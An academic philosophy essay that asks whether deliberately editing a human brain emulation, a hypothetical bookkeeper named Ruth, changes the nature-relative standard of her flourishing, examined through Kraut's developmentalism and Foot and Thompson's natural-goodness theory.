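# Whether editing a mind changes the standard by which its flourishing is judged

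## What is being asked, and an example to test answers on

Theories of welfare try to explain what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Nature-relative accounts hold that what is good for a being depends on the kind of being it is, or on its own constitution. Long solitary stretches may suit a leopard, for example, while a wolf that lives the same way is probably doing badly. Such an account supplies a standard, which is a description of a good life that particular lives can be judged against, and a being flourishes when it lives well by the standard that applies to it. The idea goes back to Aristotle. Among its modern defenders, Richard Kraut finds a living thing's good in the growth and enjoyable exercise of its natural powers, and Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson judge a living thing by how its life form, the kind of organism it is, characteristically lives.

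These accounts are hard to apply to a mind that somebody has deliberately rebuilt. Suppose a company copies a human mind into a computer and then alters the copy so that it wants nothing but its work. The altered copy might be a damaged human who is doing badly, or a new kind of being that is doing well by its own standard. Nature-relative accounts seem to allow both verdicts, and the question is which one they support.

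### Emulations and edits

An emulation is a working computer copy of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes a description by Anders Sandberg, a pioneer of emulation ethics, in which researchers scan one brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology, and run the model so that its internal causal structure is essentially the same as the original's. This shared causal structure separates an emulation from an imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory, or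 report that it had none. The difference also matters for welfare, because an emulation starts out with the organisation of a human mind, while a program that only sounds like a person gives little reason to think that a human standard applies to it.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and in May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put that goal a few decades away. The latest work is on flies. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the wiring of one fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (172,433 neurons) in a simulated body without training it. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources around it. Some pathways in the model failed to carry signals, partly because a wiring map omits electrical synapses and the brain's ongoing activity.

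An edit is a deliberate change to an emulation's desires, feelings or abilities. In another passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg points out that an emulation's mental states can be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how engineers might alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, and observe the results. Shulman expects a few such experiments to make the emulation more productive and most to leave it cognitively impaired or mentally ill, in which case the experimenters would delete it.

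How far editing could go is uncertain. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) assumes, fairly conservatively, that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, so engineers can make only "a limited set of tweaks". He still forecasts that emulations will be workaholics, perhaps working twelve hours of each subjective day, mostly because competition will favour copying the most productive people. Developers might edit emulations for safety as well as profit, and *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) lists modifying goals among the safety techniques they might use.

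All of this assumes that emulations have experiences, which some philosophers doubt. Eric Mandelbaum, whom Chomanski discusses, raises the possibility that consciousness depends on the specific neural hardware of brains. If it does, a computer copy at the level of neurons and their connections might feel nothing. The example that follows assumes that emulations do have experiences.

### Ruth

Ruth is a bookkeeper who is good at her job and likes it well enough. She likes her choir more, and she sees her friend Miriam most weekends. She agrees to a brain scan, and a company uses it to run an emulation of her, which it edits to delight in bookkeeping. The edit comes in three versions, all of which leave Ruth's memory, intelligence and skill with figures unchanged.

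| Version | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Desire edit | The wish for friends and outside interests | The ability to enjoy them |
| Capacity edit | The wish and the ability to enjoy them | The delight in bookkeeping, with no unused ability for friendship behind it |
| Copied line | Nothing further; the company starts many copies from the mind left by the capacity edit | The same mind as the capacity edit, in workers none of whom has ever been otherwise |

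After the desire edit, Ruth never asks to see Miriam and does not miss her. If Miriam turned up anyway, Ruth would be laughing within ten minutes. The part of her mind that enjoys Miriam's company is still there, but it goes unused. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe a similar worry about a human whose desires someone had engineered before birth. Other dispositions might survive at a deeper level, in conflict with the engineered desire, and remain "suppressed and thwarted". They suggest that engineers could avoid this in a digital mind by making it more unified.

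The capacity edit makes Ruth unified by removing a capacity. She recognises Miriam and can describe the holiday they took together, but she feels nothing and would like to get back to the ledger. Anyone who thought the problem with the desire edit was that it wasted an ability now has to decide whether the company has fixed that problem or made it worse.

The copied line is the version that makes the most economic sense. Hanson imagines an employer training one emulation for a job and copying it a million times, and Shulman notes that copies made from one saved state all begin with the same motives. Each copy also begins with Ruth's memories, so it will seem to remember singing in a choir. Philosophers disagree about whether copying a person continues that person's life. Shulman cites a 2009 survey on a related case, in which a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one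 elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers leaned towards saying that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards saying that the traveller dies. In the copied line, each copy is by stipulation a new being, and its memories of the choir come from Ruth's life.

This third version isolates the role of history. At the moment of copying, a worker in the copied line and the Ruth left by the capacity edit have the same abilities and experiences, and differ only in how they came to be that way. Shulman and Bostrom set out the principle that two beings that differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. But moral status concerns how much a being's interests count, not what those interests are. If a parallel principle holds for standards, the capacity edit and the copied line must get the same verdict, but if a being's past helps to fix its standard, the verdicts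 can differ.

### Why hedonists and desire theorists do not face the question

A hedonist judges how Ruth is doing by her pleasures and pains. The edit may well improve the balance, but the hedonist assesses it the same way before and after, and would do the same for a dog. On a simple desire account, a life goes well to the extent that the one who lives it gets what she wants, so an edit changes the wants but not the test. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a digital mind whose preference is that a particular red button be pressed at least once, which makes it extremely easy to satisfy. Many desire theorists add conditions. Some exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting every blade of grass on the lawns of Princeton, and others count only desires that the subject endorses. These conditions may well change the verdict on Ruth, but they apply to her whatever kind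 of being she is. A theory with one fixed list of goods for everybody also keeps the same test, so if friendship is on the list, Ruth has lost a good. Only on a nature-relative account could the edit change the test as well as the result.

### The argument

Someone who thinks that the edited Ruth is doing well can argue like this:

1. A being's nature fixes the standard for judging its life.
2. An edit can change that nature.
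3. So an edit can change the standard.
4. So an edited worker who meets the new standard flourishes.

Shulman and Bostrom observe that a digital mind could flourish by exercising its characteristic capacities, or by fulfilling an essential nature that came either from its creator's intentions or from whatever process shaped it. They discuss digital minds in general and do not ask about an edited human mind. Ruth's case is harder than theirs, because evolution and forty years of ordinary life shaped most of her and the company shaped the rest.

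Hedonists and desire theorists reject (1). For everyone else, the difficulty is that "nature" in (1) might refer to the kind a being belongs to or to the individual's own constitution.

The choice matters a great deal for (2). If Ruth's nature is her own constitution, the capacity edit has plainly changed it by removing an ability. It is less clear that the desire edit has, because the ability is still part of her constitution. But if her nature is her kind, a critic has good grounds for denying (2). A woman blinded in an accident is still human, which is why her blindness counts as a natural defect, a failure to meet the standard for humans. On this view, the company has done to Ruth roughly what the accident did to the woman. A defender of (2) might have a stronger case with the copied line, because its thousands of workers share an origin and a way of life, and it is less obvious that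 they are all defective humans.

Step (3) follows only if "nature" means the same thing in both premises. Someone who relies on kinds to make (1) plausible and on individual constitutions to make (2) plausible has equivocated. Even if the meaning stays the same, a critic might hold that the standard comes from the nature a being starts out with, so that later changes count as departures from it. That would block the argument in the case of the capacity edit but not in the case of the copied line, whose members started out as they are. Another critic might say that the relevant part of Ruth's nature is that she is a person, able to reason about how to live, and that none of the three edits changes this. An edit might also remove a being from one kind without placing it in another. Ruth would then have lost the human standard without gaining a new one, and there would be no fact about whether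 she flourishes.

Step (4) mostly follows from the earlier steps, since to flourish is to live well by the standard that applies. Two gaps remain. First, step (3) establishes that an edit *can* change the standard, but someone still has to show that this edit did. Second, the new standard, if there is one, need not match the company's job description. Ruth has kept her memory and general intelligence, and if a good life for the new kind of being involves using them widely, twelve hours a day of reconciling accounts could be a poor life even by the new standard, however much she enjoys it.

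### Four separate questions

Two people could agree that the edited Ruth flourishes and still disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, usually because they are answering different questions.

One question is which standard applies. Shulman warns that competitive pressure to edit emulations might eventually produce a population that earlier generations would have considered "utterly devoid of value". Those generations might be right, but they would be judging by their own standard, which may no longer apply if the argument above is correct. The answer also affects who counts as vulnerable. Chomanski starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which you are vulnerable to someone if your flourishing requires something you lack, you can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. If the human standard applies to Ruth, a company that controls her access to other people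 is withholding something she needs. If a new standard applies and doesn't include friendship, she isn't vulnerable to the company in this way, at least as far as friends are concerned.

Once a standard is chosen, the next question is how well Ruth meets it. No edit guarantees that she will. If she is built for bookkeeping but spends her days idle because the company has run out of clients, she is doing badly by both the new standard and the old one. Her own opinion is evidence of how well she is doing, but on most nature-relative accounts it does not settle the question. Hanson predicts that being an emulation will seem good to most emulations, and a critic can accept this prediction while thinking that many of them live badly.

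How much welfare a life contains is a separate question from how well it meets the standard for its kind. A tick that feeds, mates and lays its eggs has done everything a tick could be expected to do, but it is doubtful that its life contains much welfare. A similar problem arises for minds that might flourish more than humans. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could at least equal humans at flourishing, and probably go somewhat beyond them, but they admit that it is less clear how to understand radically superhuman flourishing on this kind of account. We can use a standard to judge how close a being has come to a good life of its sort, but we need a further theory to compare one sort with another. So even if (4) is true, the edited Ruth could have much less welfare than she had before.

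The last question is whether the edit harmed anyone, which depends on what the one edited had before and lost. Shulman and Bostrom note that programmers who build a mind from nothing may have no obvious default to defer to, since they have to give it some preferences. The company did have a default, which was Ruth as she came out of the scanner. Bradley and Saad use "harm" for damage to someone's interests, and they allow that one can wrong a person without harming them, for instance by taking a reckless risk that turns out well. The Ruth who remains after the capacity edit might flourish by a new standard even though the edit took the choir and Miriam from her. A worker in the copied line never had either to lose, but could still be living badly.

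## Kraut: flourishing as the exercise of developed powers

In *What Is Good and Why*, Kraut (2007) seeks a single account of what "good for" means when people say that rain is good for lettuces, that long walks are good for dogs and that a friend is good for somebody. He calls his account developmentalism.

Kraut proposes that one thing is "good for" another when their properties fit each other so that the first serves the second well. The phrase can't in general mean "good from one's point of view", because things can be good for a lettuce, which has no point of view. He thinks living things flourish by growing, maturing and making full use of the powers that they "naturally have at an early stage of their existence", provided conditions are favourable. Disease, injury and the loss of organs are bad for a living thing because they get in the way of this.

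For the human version, Kraut relies more on common sense than on biology. He sorts human powers into cognitive, emotional, sensory, social and physical ones, and gives them roughly equal weight. A person flourishes by having these powers, developing them and enjoying their use. Much of his evidence comes from childhood. A toddler wants to put coins in her mouth and has no plans for her life, so neither her desires nor her plans are much of a guide to what is good for her. For her sake, her parents set about changing what she wants. A developmentalist therefore can't object to the company that edited Ruth merely because it shaped her desires, since every parent does that. The objection has to be that her new desires leave some of her powers unused.

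Kraut also adopts the "plausible working hypothesis" that something can be good for a person only if she enjoys it. Fletcher (2009), reviewing *What is Good and Why*, calls the result a hybrid, in which using a power is a candidate for being good for someone but counts only if she enjoys it. Enjoyment without the right activity isn't enough. Kraut thinks that stimulating the pleasure centres of an animal's brain could be very bad for it on balance if the stimulation kept it from the behaviour that makes up a healthy life for its kind.

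Sobel (2010), in *The Limits of the Explanatory Power of Developmentalism*, points out that Kraut also resists tying greater enjoyment to greater benefit. Ruth used to like bookkeeping well enough and now adores it, but the work already met the condition before the edit, so her extra enjoyment adds no benefit on its own. Sobel regards this as a flaw, because most people would say that, other things being equal, a profession you would love is better for you than one you would only enjoy. If Sobel is right, the edit did Ruth some good that developmentalism leaves out.

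### One formula for every living thing

Kraut counts it as an advantage of his account that "good for" names the same relation for people as for all other creatures. In *Welfare Invariabilism*, Lin (2018) argues for the closely related claim that a single theory of welfare is true of every being that has welfare. Lin doubts that anything could explain why a theory would hold for some subjects and not others.

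Kraut can say that a swallow and a trout both benefit from the same thing, using their natural powers, even though their powers differ and flying belongs to a good life only for the swallow. Developmentalism therefore need not be the sort of view that Lin opposes, though it looks like one at first. Schukraft (2020), in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, makes the same move with a different common factor. If flying is good for a bird because it lets the bird find food, reach a mate and escape from predators, then flying is only a means, and the bird and the fish may well ultimately benefit from the same thing, such as the pleasures and satisfied desires that free movement makes possible.

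Does that make one theory or many? Frugé, in *Structuring Wellbeing*, offers a useful distinction between the things that make a life go well and whatever makes those things good for that particular subject. One of Frugé's illustrations is a building of more than six storeys in a town whose law allows only five. The height makes the building illegal, but only because of the law, and under another town's law the same building might be fine. Developmentalism has one law, that the enjoyable use of natural powers is good for their owner, and under that law each kind of creature gets its own list of goods. (Frugé prefers a different law, on which things become good for you through your valuing them.)

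Ishida (2024), in *Welfare Subjectivism, Sophistication, and Procedural Perfectionism*, defends a similar theory. Ishida judges each subject's welfare by the most sophisticated kind of favourable attitude the subject is capable of. This might be satisfaction with life as a whole for an adult and simple pleasure for a newborn. Ishida counts this as one theory because the same rule selects the test in every case.

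The enjoyment condition makes Kraut's formula slightly less unified. An oak cannot enjoy anything, so the condition can apply only to creatures with feelings. This restriction is sensible, but Kraut argues for the condition separately, as Sobel notes, and does not derive it from anything people share with oaks.

If developmentalism is true, no edit can change the formula. An edit could at most change what Ruth must do to flourish, and whether it does depends on whose powers the formula refers to.

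### Whose powers count

"Natural powers" might mean the powers that are normal for a species or the powers that a particular individual has. Kraut probably moves between the two meanings because they are much the same for most people. In a passage LeBar quotes in *Development and Reasons*, Kraut tells readers to look for the growth and development that "best suits things of its kind", and in his remark about pleasure centres he also judges the animal against its kind. But his idea of a match suggests the individual meaning. If a doctor's life is good for a man, Kraut says, there must be some match between that life and *him*, and the same life might not suit his brother.

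The two ideas fit together well enough in ordinary cases. The kind could determine which powers matter, while an individual's talents and temperament determine how best to use them. How the ideas apply to someone who lacks one of the powers altogether is much less clear. Sobel complains that Kraut never gives a general way to identify a species' relevant powers, and Kahane (2007), in *Meditations on the flourishing and the fallen*, likewise asks for clear criteria for what counts as a natural capacity and what counts as developing it properly.

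The word "natural" rules out the purposes that other people have for a thing, which is why Kraut says that what is good for a car is what serves people. It doesn't rule out trained skills. Nobody is born able to reconcile accounts, but doing so uses cognitive powers that nearly everyone is born with. The delight that the company installed is a harder case, because it did not grow out of anything in Ruth's childhood. However, the enjoyment condition requires only that she enjoy what she does, whatever the source of the enjoyment, so an installed delight seems to satisfy it as well as any other.

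A larger gap is that Kraut describes flourishing as "primarily a biological phenomenon", while an emulation has no cells and at most a simulated body. If physical powers weigh as much as the others, even an unedited emulation lacks much of what is on the human list. A developmentalist could refuse to apply the theory to emulations. A more generous one would treat Ruth's mental powers as human powers that happen to run on a computer, and ask what the edits do to them.

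After the desire edit, both readings give the same answer, because Ruth can still enjoy a friend's company, as most humans can. Her social powers lie idle, and she has little to feel anything about except her ledgers. She gets some good out of the bookkeeping, but by Kraut's account she is not flourishing, and her contentment doesn't change that. Somebody could easily remedy this by arranging a visit from Miriam. Ruth would then use her idle powers and enjoy using them, which is all that Kraut requires.

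The two readings differ after the capacity edit. On the species reading, Ruth still needs friendship, but nobody can now give it to her. She would not enjoy the visit, so by the enjoyment condition it would do her no good, and only reversing the edit would help. On the individual reading, she has no unused social power. She has fewer powers than before and comes closer to using all of them.

That result should worry anyone who favours the individual reading, because it means the company can improve Ruth's score by deleting whatever the job doesn't need. It could go on to remove her ear for music and her curiosity about the clients, until all she could do was reconcile accounts. If she then did that all day, the individual reading would count her as flourishing.

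Kraut says that injuries and lost organs are bad for a living thing because they impede the faculties that it had, by nature, early on. This counts against judging an individual only by its present powers. By that standard, a woman who lost her sight would have one power fewer to exercise but would not fall short in any way. So the individual reading is stronger if the standard is the powers that the individual started with. It then agrees with the species reading that the capacity edit was bad for Ruth, but the two readings differ about the workers in the copied line, who never had the ability. Kraut's definition gives little guidance about these workers because it presupposes an early stage of life in which powers have yet to develop, and each worker begins as a middle-aged bookkeeper with memories of someone else's childhood.

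### Does the theory explain its list?

Sobel mainly objects that Kraut offers a sensible list of goods without a theory of what they have in common. "Developing properly" could mean little more than improving, and a "power" could be almost anything a living thing can do. Even a desire theorist could accept an account this vague, since our powers include forming preferences and trying to satisfy them. Sobel considers three possible sources for the detail the account needs.

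Kraut might derive the list from what plants, animals and people share, and only then compare it with common opinion. Sobel thinks Foot argues this way, but Kraut mostly doesn't. When Kraut denies that it is good for us to develop our destructive powers, he says only that we can see no merit in the idea, and makes no comparison with other living things. He might instead take the list straight from common opinion, but then his theory can't explain or justify those opinions, because it only restates them.

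The third possibility is reflective equilibrium, in which general ideas about living things and judgements about particular cases correct each other until they settle. Sobel recommends this reading, and it fits how Kraut describes his own method. Kraut denies that whatever nature gives us must be good for us, but he says that the notion of a power waiting to develop helps us organise our beliefs about the good. Sobel replies that the general ideas still contribute too little to Kraut's conclusions. For instance, nothing Kraut has said about living things in general supports his claim that the different powers matter about equally.

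Developmentalism's reliance on shared opinion is easy to set aside for ordinary people, because hardly anyone doubts that friendship is good for them. It is harder to set aside for the capacity edit, because opinions about Ruth conflict, and the theory has least to offer where people disagree. A developmentalist who insists that Ruth still needs friends is extending a judgement about humans to her. The judgement may be right about her too, but the appeal to powers does not yet give a reason to think so.

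Kraut objects that desire theorists treat the satisfaction of any desire as good, whatever the desire is for. Fletcher argues that the same objection applies to Kraut's developmentalism, because if any enjoyable exercise of a power is good, it doesn't matter what people exercise their powers on. Spending twelve hours on invoices would be good for someone who enjoyed it, and so would skilfully tormenting a colleague. Kraut concedes that it is implausible to call destructive activity good in itself for the person who does it, but explains that developmentalism is only a generalisation about what is good for us. Fletcher replies that this avoids the counterexample by making the theory less ambitious than it looked.

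This concession matters more for Ruth than for most people. A generalisation about human lives can have exceptions, and a deliberately altered mind is where one would expect to find them. The invoices are a milder problem, because Kraut can agree that they do Ruth some good and say that the trouble is how much else is missing.

Both critics also object to Kraut's claim that pain is bad because it is a disorder of the sensory system. Fletcher says that if you poke somebody with a stick and it hurts, that person's sensory system is working perfectly. Sobel adds that failing to feel such things might itself be a pathology. Loneliness raises the same difficulty. Ruth goes for months without seeing a friend and feels nothing. If loneliness is a disorder, the company has cured her of it, but if it is a healthy response to isolation, she has lost a useful warning.

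LeBar objects that Kraut treats reason as one power among several. For Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics, practical wisdom directed the development of all the other powers, because human powers can combine into many different lives and each person has to work out which to lead. The desire edit illustrates the difference. Ruth reasons as well as before, but the company has settled in advance what she will want from her life. Kraut could say that she uses her cognitive powers narrowly, just as she leaves her social powers idle. On the ancient view the damage is more general, because the power that should have organised the others has much less to decide. Kraut could adopt this view, and von Kriegstein (2024), in *Perfection and Success*, already counts developmentalism as a close relative of perfectionism. But Kraut would then give up some of the unity he prizes, because an oak has no power that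 directs the others.

LeBar also gives an example of a wrong without a harm. If you break a promise to me and that leaves me better off, I may still have a complaint against you, and looking only at what is good for me won't explain it. Ruth might have the same sort of complaint against the company.

### Kraut's later view

Kraut has since changed his mind about why the use of our powers is good. In *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017), the lectures behind his book *The Quality of Life* (2018), he defends what he calls experientialism, the view that well-being has many components, all of them experiences, and that pleasure is only one of them. He says you would be deeply disappointed if someone could give you the pleasure of a concert without the sound of the orchestra.

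Kraut keeps a developmental element, since he thinks the best experiences come to people whose powers have matured. But Theunissen (2023), in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, sees a clean break with his earlier book, because activity now matters only for the experiences it brings. Kraut also holds that an experience is no less valuable for being an illusion.

Kraut would still not say that the edited Ruth is living as well as a person can. In one of his examples, a three-year-old has access to an experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device for giving a brain any experience its owner chooses. She chooses chocolate cake, and every two years she comes out and chooses it again because she has never known anything better. She is completely satisfied, but Kraut thinks her life is a poor one because it is so narrow, and it would be no better if the cake were real. He holds that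 nobody is "sovereign" about what is good for them, so her satisfaction does not settle the matter. Bookkeeping is a good deal richer than eating cake, since it involves reasoning and the small triumph of finding the missing forty pounds. But it is still one sort of experience where Ruth used to have several, so Kraut would presumably rank her new life below her old one.

Kraut's grounds for that ranking have changed, though. In 2007 he treated an idle power as a shortfall in itself, but on his later view it matters only because of the experiences its owner misses. As long as Miriam stays away and nothing else brings the idle ability into use, Ruth's days after the desire edit feel almost exactly like those after the capacity edit, and like those of a worker in the copied line. Kraut now has to place all three at about the same level, and it mostly no longer matters whose powers count.

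Kraut's standard depends much less on a creature's kind in *The Quality of Life*. McMahan, reviewing the book, quotes Kraut's claim that pleasure on its own cannot vary in value with the sort of creature that feels it. If the same is true of other experiences, the edit moves Ruth down a scale that applies to everyone rather than giving her a new standard. Her nature then matters only because it limits which experiences she can have.

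The later view also makes some deceptive remedies acceptable. Kraut argued in 2007 that a man deceived by a perfect pretence of love doesn't benefit from it, just as imaginary exercise doesn't develop the body. Sobel replies that the man might learn a lot and do better in his next relationship. On the later view, the pretence doesn't make him worse off as long as he never finds out. This matters in practice for an emulation, because the company could control nearly everything she sees and hears. It could remedy the desire edit with a puppet Miriam, and it could give the emulation invented ledgers if there were no more clients.

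McMahan would reject the puppet, since he cannot accept that loving illusory people is as good for us as loving real ones. Theunissen's argument gives a reason to reject the ledgers. We are conscious of the activities that are good for us, but it doesn't follow that we do them for the sake of the conscious states. Someone who sets out to achieve something can also fail without knowing it. Ruth would enjoy balancing the books of firms that don't exist, but she would not be doing what she thought she was doing.

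McMahan also uses a case in which only the past differs. In Thomas Nagel's example, a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. Kraut holds that the adult and a real infant have the same level of well-being. McMahan thinks that the adult's condition can be bad for him while the infant's is good. He compares the adult with a woman whose genes never allowed her more than an infant's simple pleasures, and he judges that her life is worth living even if the injured man's is not. If he is right, the capacity edit could be worse for Ruth than the same state of mind is for a worker in the copied line. The parallel is loose, because McMahan explains the difference by saying that the injured man's state is unworthy of someone who was once a person, and Ruth is still a person who can reason and remember. McMahan also admits that he has no good explanation of why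 the same state isn't degrading for an infant who will one day be a person.

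## Foot and Thompson: judging a living thing by its life form

Kraut left it unclear whether Ruth's standard comes from the powers people normally have or from the powers she has. Foot and Thompson think the standard comes from the kind of organism being judged. On their account, you can't say how well an organism is doing, or even what its parts are, until you know what kind of organism it is. If they are right, and Ruth is still human after the company edits her, the human standard still applies to her and she falls short of it.

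### How a life form sets a standard

Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, imagines a jellyfish expert who finds a strange specimen on a distant reef. It has short tentacles, a very thin bell and an unusual number of mouths, and the expert suspects that it is a cross jelly deformed by pollution. More then turn up all over the reef, and later many miles to the south, where the pollution could not have reached. The expert realises that this is a new species, names it the umbrella jelly, and now thinks that the first specimen was sound apart from a few broken tentacles. A different standard applies to the same animal because it belongs to a different kind from the one the expert had in mind.

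The expert then writes a monograph full of sentences like "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles". Thompson calls these natural-historical judgments, and they are familiar from field guides and nature documentaries, in sentences such as "the bobcat has four legs" and "cherries bloom in spring". "The bobcat has four legs" would stay true even if most bobcats lost a leg in accidents, so it is neither a universal nor a statistical claim. In another of Thompson's examples, the monograph describes how "the egg" becomes a polyp and then an adult, even though nearly all the eggs must die before they get that far, since each adult lays hundreds and the population stays roughly level.

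A natural-historical judgment describes how a kind of creature lives, and an individual that doesn't fit the description has a natural defect. The bobcat has four legs, so a bobcat with three is defective in its legs. A natural defect implies no blame, and the same organism may do very well by some other standard. Thompson mentions a tree that is badly deformed as a Japanese black pine but wins a prize at a bonsai exhibition. Similarly, the edited Ruth might well excel by the company's standard for bookkeeping.

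Not every general truth supports a verdict of this sort. Minnesota winters are cold, but there is nothing defective about a mild one. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, reconstructs the account as three conditions that a statement about a life form has to meet. "The bobcat hunts at dawn and dusk" meets all of them:

1. **It is true as a generic statement.** Bobcats do hunt at those times, allowing for exceptions.
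2. **It has a place in a circle of ends and means.** The bobcat hunts at dawn and dusk in order to stalk its prey with stealth, and it has sharp eyesight in order to hunt at dawn and dusk. So the hunting is a means to one thing and an end for another, and both of those things are good in the life of a bobcat. "In order to" does not imply that anybody planned this, only that the stealth depends on the hunting hours.
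3. **Its truth does not depend on anyone's judging.** It would be true if nobody had ever studied bobcats or made any judgment about them.

A bobcat that slept through the twilight and blundered after rabbits at noon would therefore have a natural defect.

Moosavi also gives cases that fail. A tiger might survive because the fur on its face reminds a hunter of his mother, but tigers in general have no such markings, so a tiger without them is not defective. Short wool in summer keeps some domestic sheep from overheating, but nothing else about the sheep is there for the sake of short wool, so an unshorn sheep is at a disadvantage but not defective. A volcano forms, becomes active and erupts, each stage causing the next, but none of this is good for the volcano. A car has a carburettor in order to burn fuel, but that is true only because people have thought about cars and what they want from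 them.

The requirement that the ends be good comes largely from Foot, who saw a gap in Thompson's account. She holds that a living thing can be defective in some trait only if that trait plays a part in the life of its species, which for plants and animals means development, self-maintenance and reproduction. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she compared the peacock's tail with the blue patch on a blue tit. The peacock needs his colours to get a mate. As far as she knew, the patch did nothing for the blue tit, so a bird without one would be odd but not defective.

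This addition makes the account more plausible, but nobody can then apply it without some prior idea of what is good in a creature's life. Moosavi accepts this. This requirement causes little trouble with bobcats, since hardly anyone disputes that eating is good for a bobcat, but it could cause much more with people.

### From animals to the human will

Foot thinks that human good goes well beyond survival and reproduction. In *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, Levy (2009) summarises Foot's argument that people need to clothe themselves and to pursue love and friendship, and that for these they need virtues such as industriousness, loyalty and fairness. Foot borrows Peter Geach's comparison that humans need virtues as bees need stings.

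Foot moves from animals to morality through practical reason, the ability to act on reasons. In the interview, she gives the example of alcohol. Animals that liked it and had plenty would probably drink themselves to death, but human beings can learn what it does to them and hold back. So a human being can have or lack the virtue of temperance. Foot thinks a will can be in good or bad order, just as eyesight can, and she sees no change of logic between saying that a deer needs to be swift and saying that a person needs to be temperate.

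It follows that a person can be defective in failing to recognise a reason, whatever she wants. Foot asks about a young smoker who doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. If we think he is being silly, she argues, we already accept that practical reason involves more than pursuing what you care about. She counts the failure to look after yourself as a defect of the will, along with injustice. We can assess desires in the same way. *Virtues as Perfections of Human Powers* (2020) identifies reason, will and desire as the powers that moral judgments are about.

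Critics doubt that any of this is compatible with evolutionary biology. In *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, Moosavi separates two versions of their objection. One is that natural selection may have fitted human beings for xenophobia and infanticide as well as for kindness, so conduct that nearly everyone condemns could meet a standard drawn from human nature. The other is that biological functions serve the spread of genes, which is different from the flourishing of the organism. The standard reply, which Micah Lott and John Hacker-Wright both give, is that a natural history describes how a creature lives, not how its traits evolved. Human beings characteristically live by practical reason, and we can't learn from empirical science what counts as a good reason. Eckert (2025) credits Elizabeth Anscombe with a similar insight, that we can understand what it means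 to keep a promise without doing any sociology. The reply answers the worry about xenophobia and infanticide, but Moosavi points out that norms of practical reason are no more obviously part of nature than moral norms are, so it becomes unclear what makes the theory naturalistic. The reply also implies that biology can't settle whether Ruth needs friends.

### A good specimen and a good life

The account so far is about how good a specimen something is, which seems different from how well its life goes for it. Foot remarks that the swiftest deer, running ahead of the others, may be the one that falls into the hunter's trap. Some readers have concluded that she thinks being a good member of your kind usually benefits you but sometimes doesn't.

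Lott (2018) argues in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that the connection is closer. The argument relies on a distinction between having a capacity in good order and being able to exercise it. An elephant at the bottom of the Indian Ocean may have excellent lungs, but it can't breathe. The good of an elephant is to live as elephants characteristically live, which requires both sound capacities and surroundings that let it use them. Something is good *for* an elephant if it supports that life. Lung damage is bad for it because it can no longer do one of the things that make up its good. The deer is harmed by the trap, not by its own swiftness, because the trap stops it from living as deer do and may also break its leg.

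Lott considers two awkward cases. Wolves in a zoo get healthy food without the danger of hunting, and seem better off than wild wolves. Lott agrees that the food benefits them, because it keeps their bodies working as a wolf's body should, but thinks they are worse off in one respect because they no longer hunt. Bull elk fight each other for females, and some are injured or killed. Lott considers the fighting a good exercise of an elk's capacities, but the injuries bad because they stop the elk from doing other things that elk do. Elk might get hurt less if they settled their disputes by debating and voting, but a creature that could do that would not be an elk.

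Lott starts from the idea that an animal's good is its characteristic life, so the argument probably won't persuade anyone who thinks the zoo wolves are simply lucky. But if Lott has read Foot correctly, Foot can't call the edited Ruth a defective human and leave open whether the defect is bad for Ruth.

### The verdict on Ruth

Suppose that Ruth is still human after the scan and the edit, which is a large assumption. "Human beings make friends" looks like a natural-historical judgment. It is true in general, even though some people live as hermits. People make friends partly to have help and company, and they are loyal partly to keep their friends, so friendship is both a means and an end. The judgment would also be true if nobody had ever remarked on it. Foot counts affection and friendship among the ordinary human goods.

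After the desire edit, Ruth can still enjoy spending time with Miriam but has no wish to. Unlike the elephant in the ocean, she may have nothing in her surroundings stopping her. She lacks a desire that human beings characteristically have, and if friendship gives people a reason to seek each other out, she also fails to respond to that reason. Foot would have grounds for calling this a defect of the will, though the company is to blame for it. The capacity edit leaves that defect in place and adds another, since Ruth now can't enjoy a friend even if one turns up. On one reading of Kraut, the company could improve her score by deleting whatever she wasn't using. Here the standard stays the same, so every deletion takes her further from it.

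Ruth's contentment changes neither verdict, just as a three-legged bobcat is still missing a leg even if it doesn't mind. But her pleasure in her ledgers could be a real good in a life with two serious defects. Moosavi notes that Rosalind Hursthouse, who defends a similar theory, includes enjoyment and freedom from pain among the characteristic goods of sentient animals.

The installed delight may also be a kind of damage itself. In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson suspects that people who keep chimpanzees in zoos and teach them basic sign language are deforming chimpanzee life, and he compares this to foot-binding. If he is right, you can deform an animal by adding something as well as by taking something away. Many healthy people love their work, so the delight alone would hardly be a defect, but a delight that leaves no room for anything else might be.

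Foot argues that enjoyment isn't enough for a good life. Her example is Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children. She says that somebody who made it possible for them to go on getting their pleasures would surely not have benefited them. The example is persuasive about the Wests but doesn't carry over well to Ruth, whose pleasures are harmless. Foot understands happiness as the enjoyment of good things, which are what an innocent will aims at, and a set of balanced accounts seems innocent enough. She adds that some lives are superficial, and that a person might say on his deathbed that he had wasted much of his life on things that didn't matter, but she admits she hasn't explored this idea very far.

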